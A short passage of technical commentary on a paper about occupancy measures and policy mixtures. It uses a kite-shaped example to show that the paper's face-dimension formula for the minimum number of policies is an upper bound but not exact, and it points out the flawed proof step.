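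The paper also gives a formula for the smallest number of policies needed. For each occupancy measure with the required totals, take the dimension of the smallest face containing it; the formula is one more than the lowest of these dimensions. This is a correct upper bound, but the kite shows that it is not always the exact number. Only one occupancy measure has the totals (1, 0.5), and all its entries are positive, so the smallest face containing it is the whole kite. The kite has two dimensions, so the formula gives three policies, but an equal mixture of SM and MS is enough. The proof wrongly assumes that the smallest face containing a mixture contains only mixtures of the same policies. The k + 1 result does not depend on this step.
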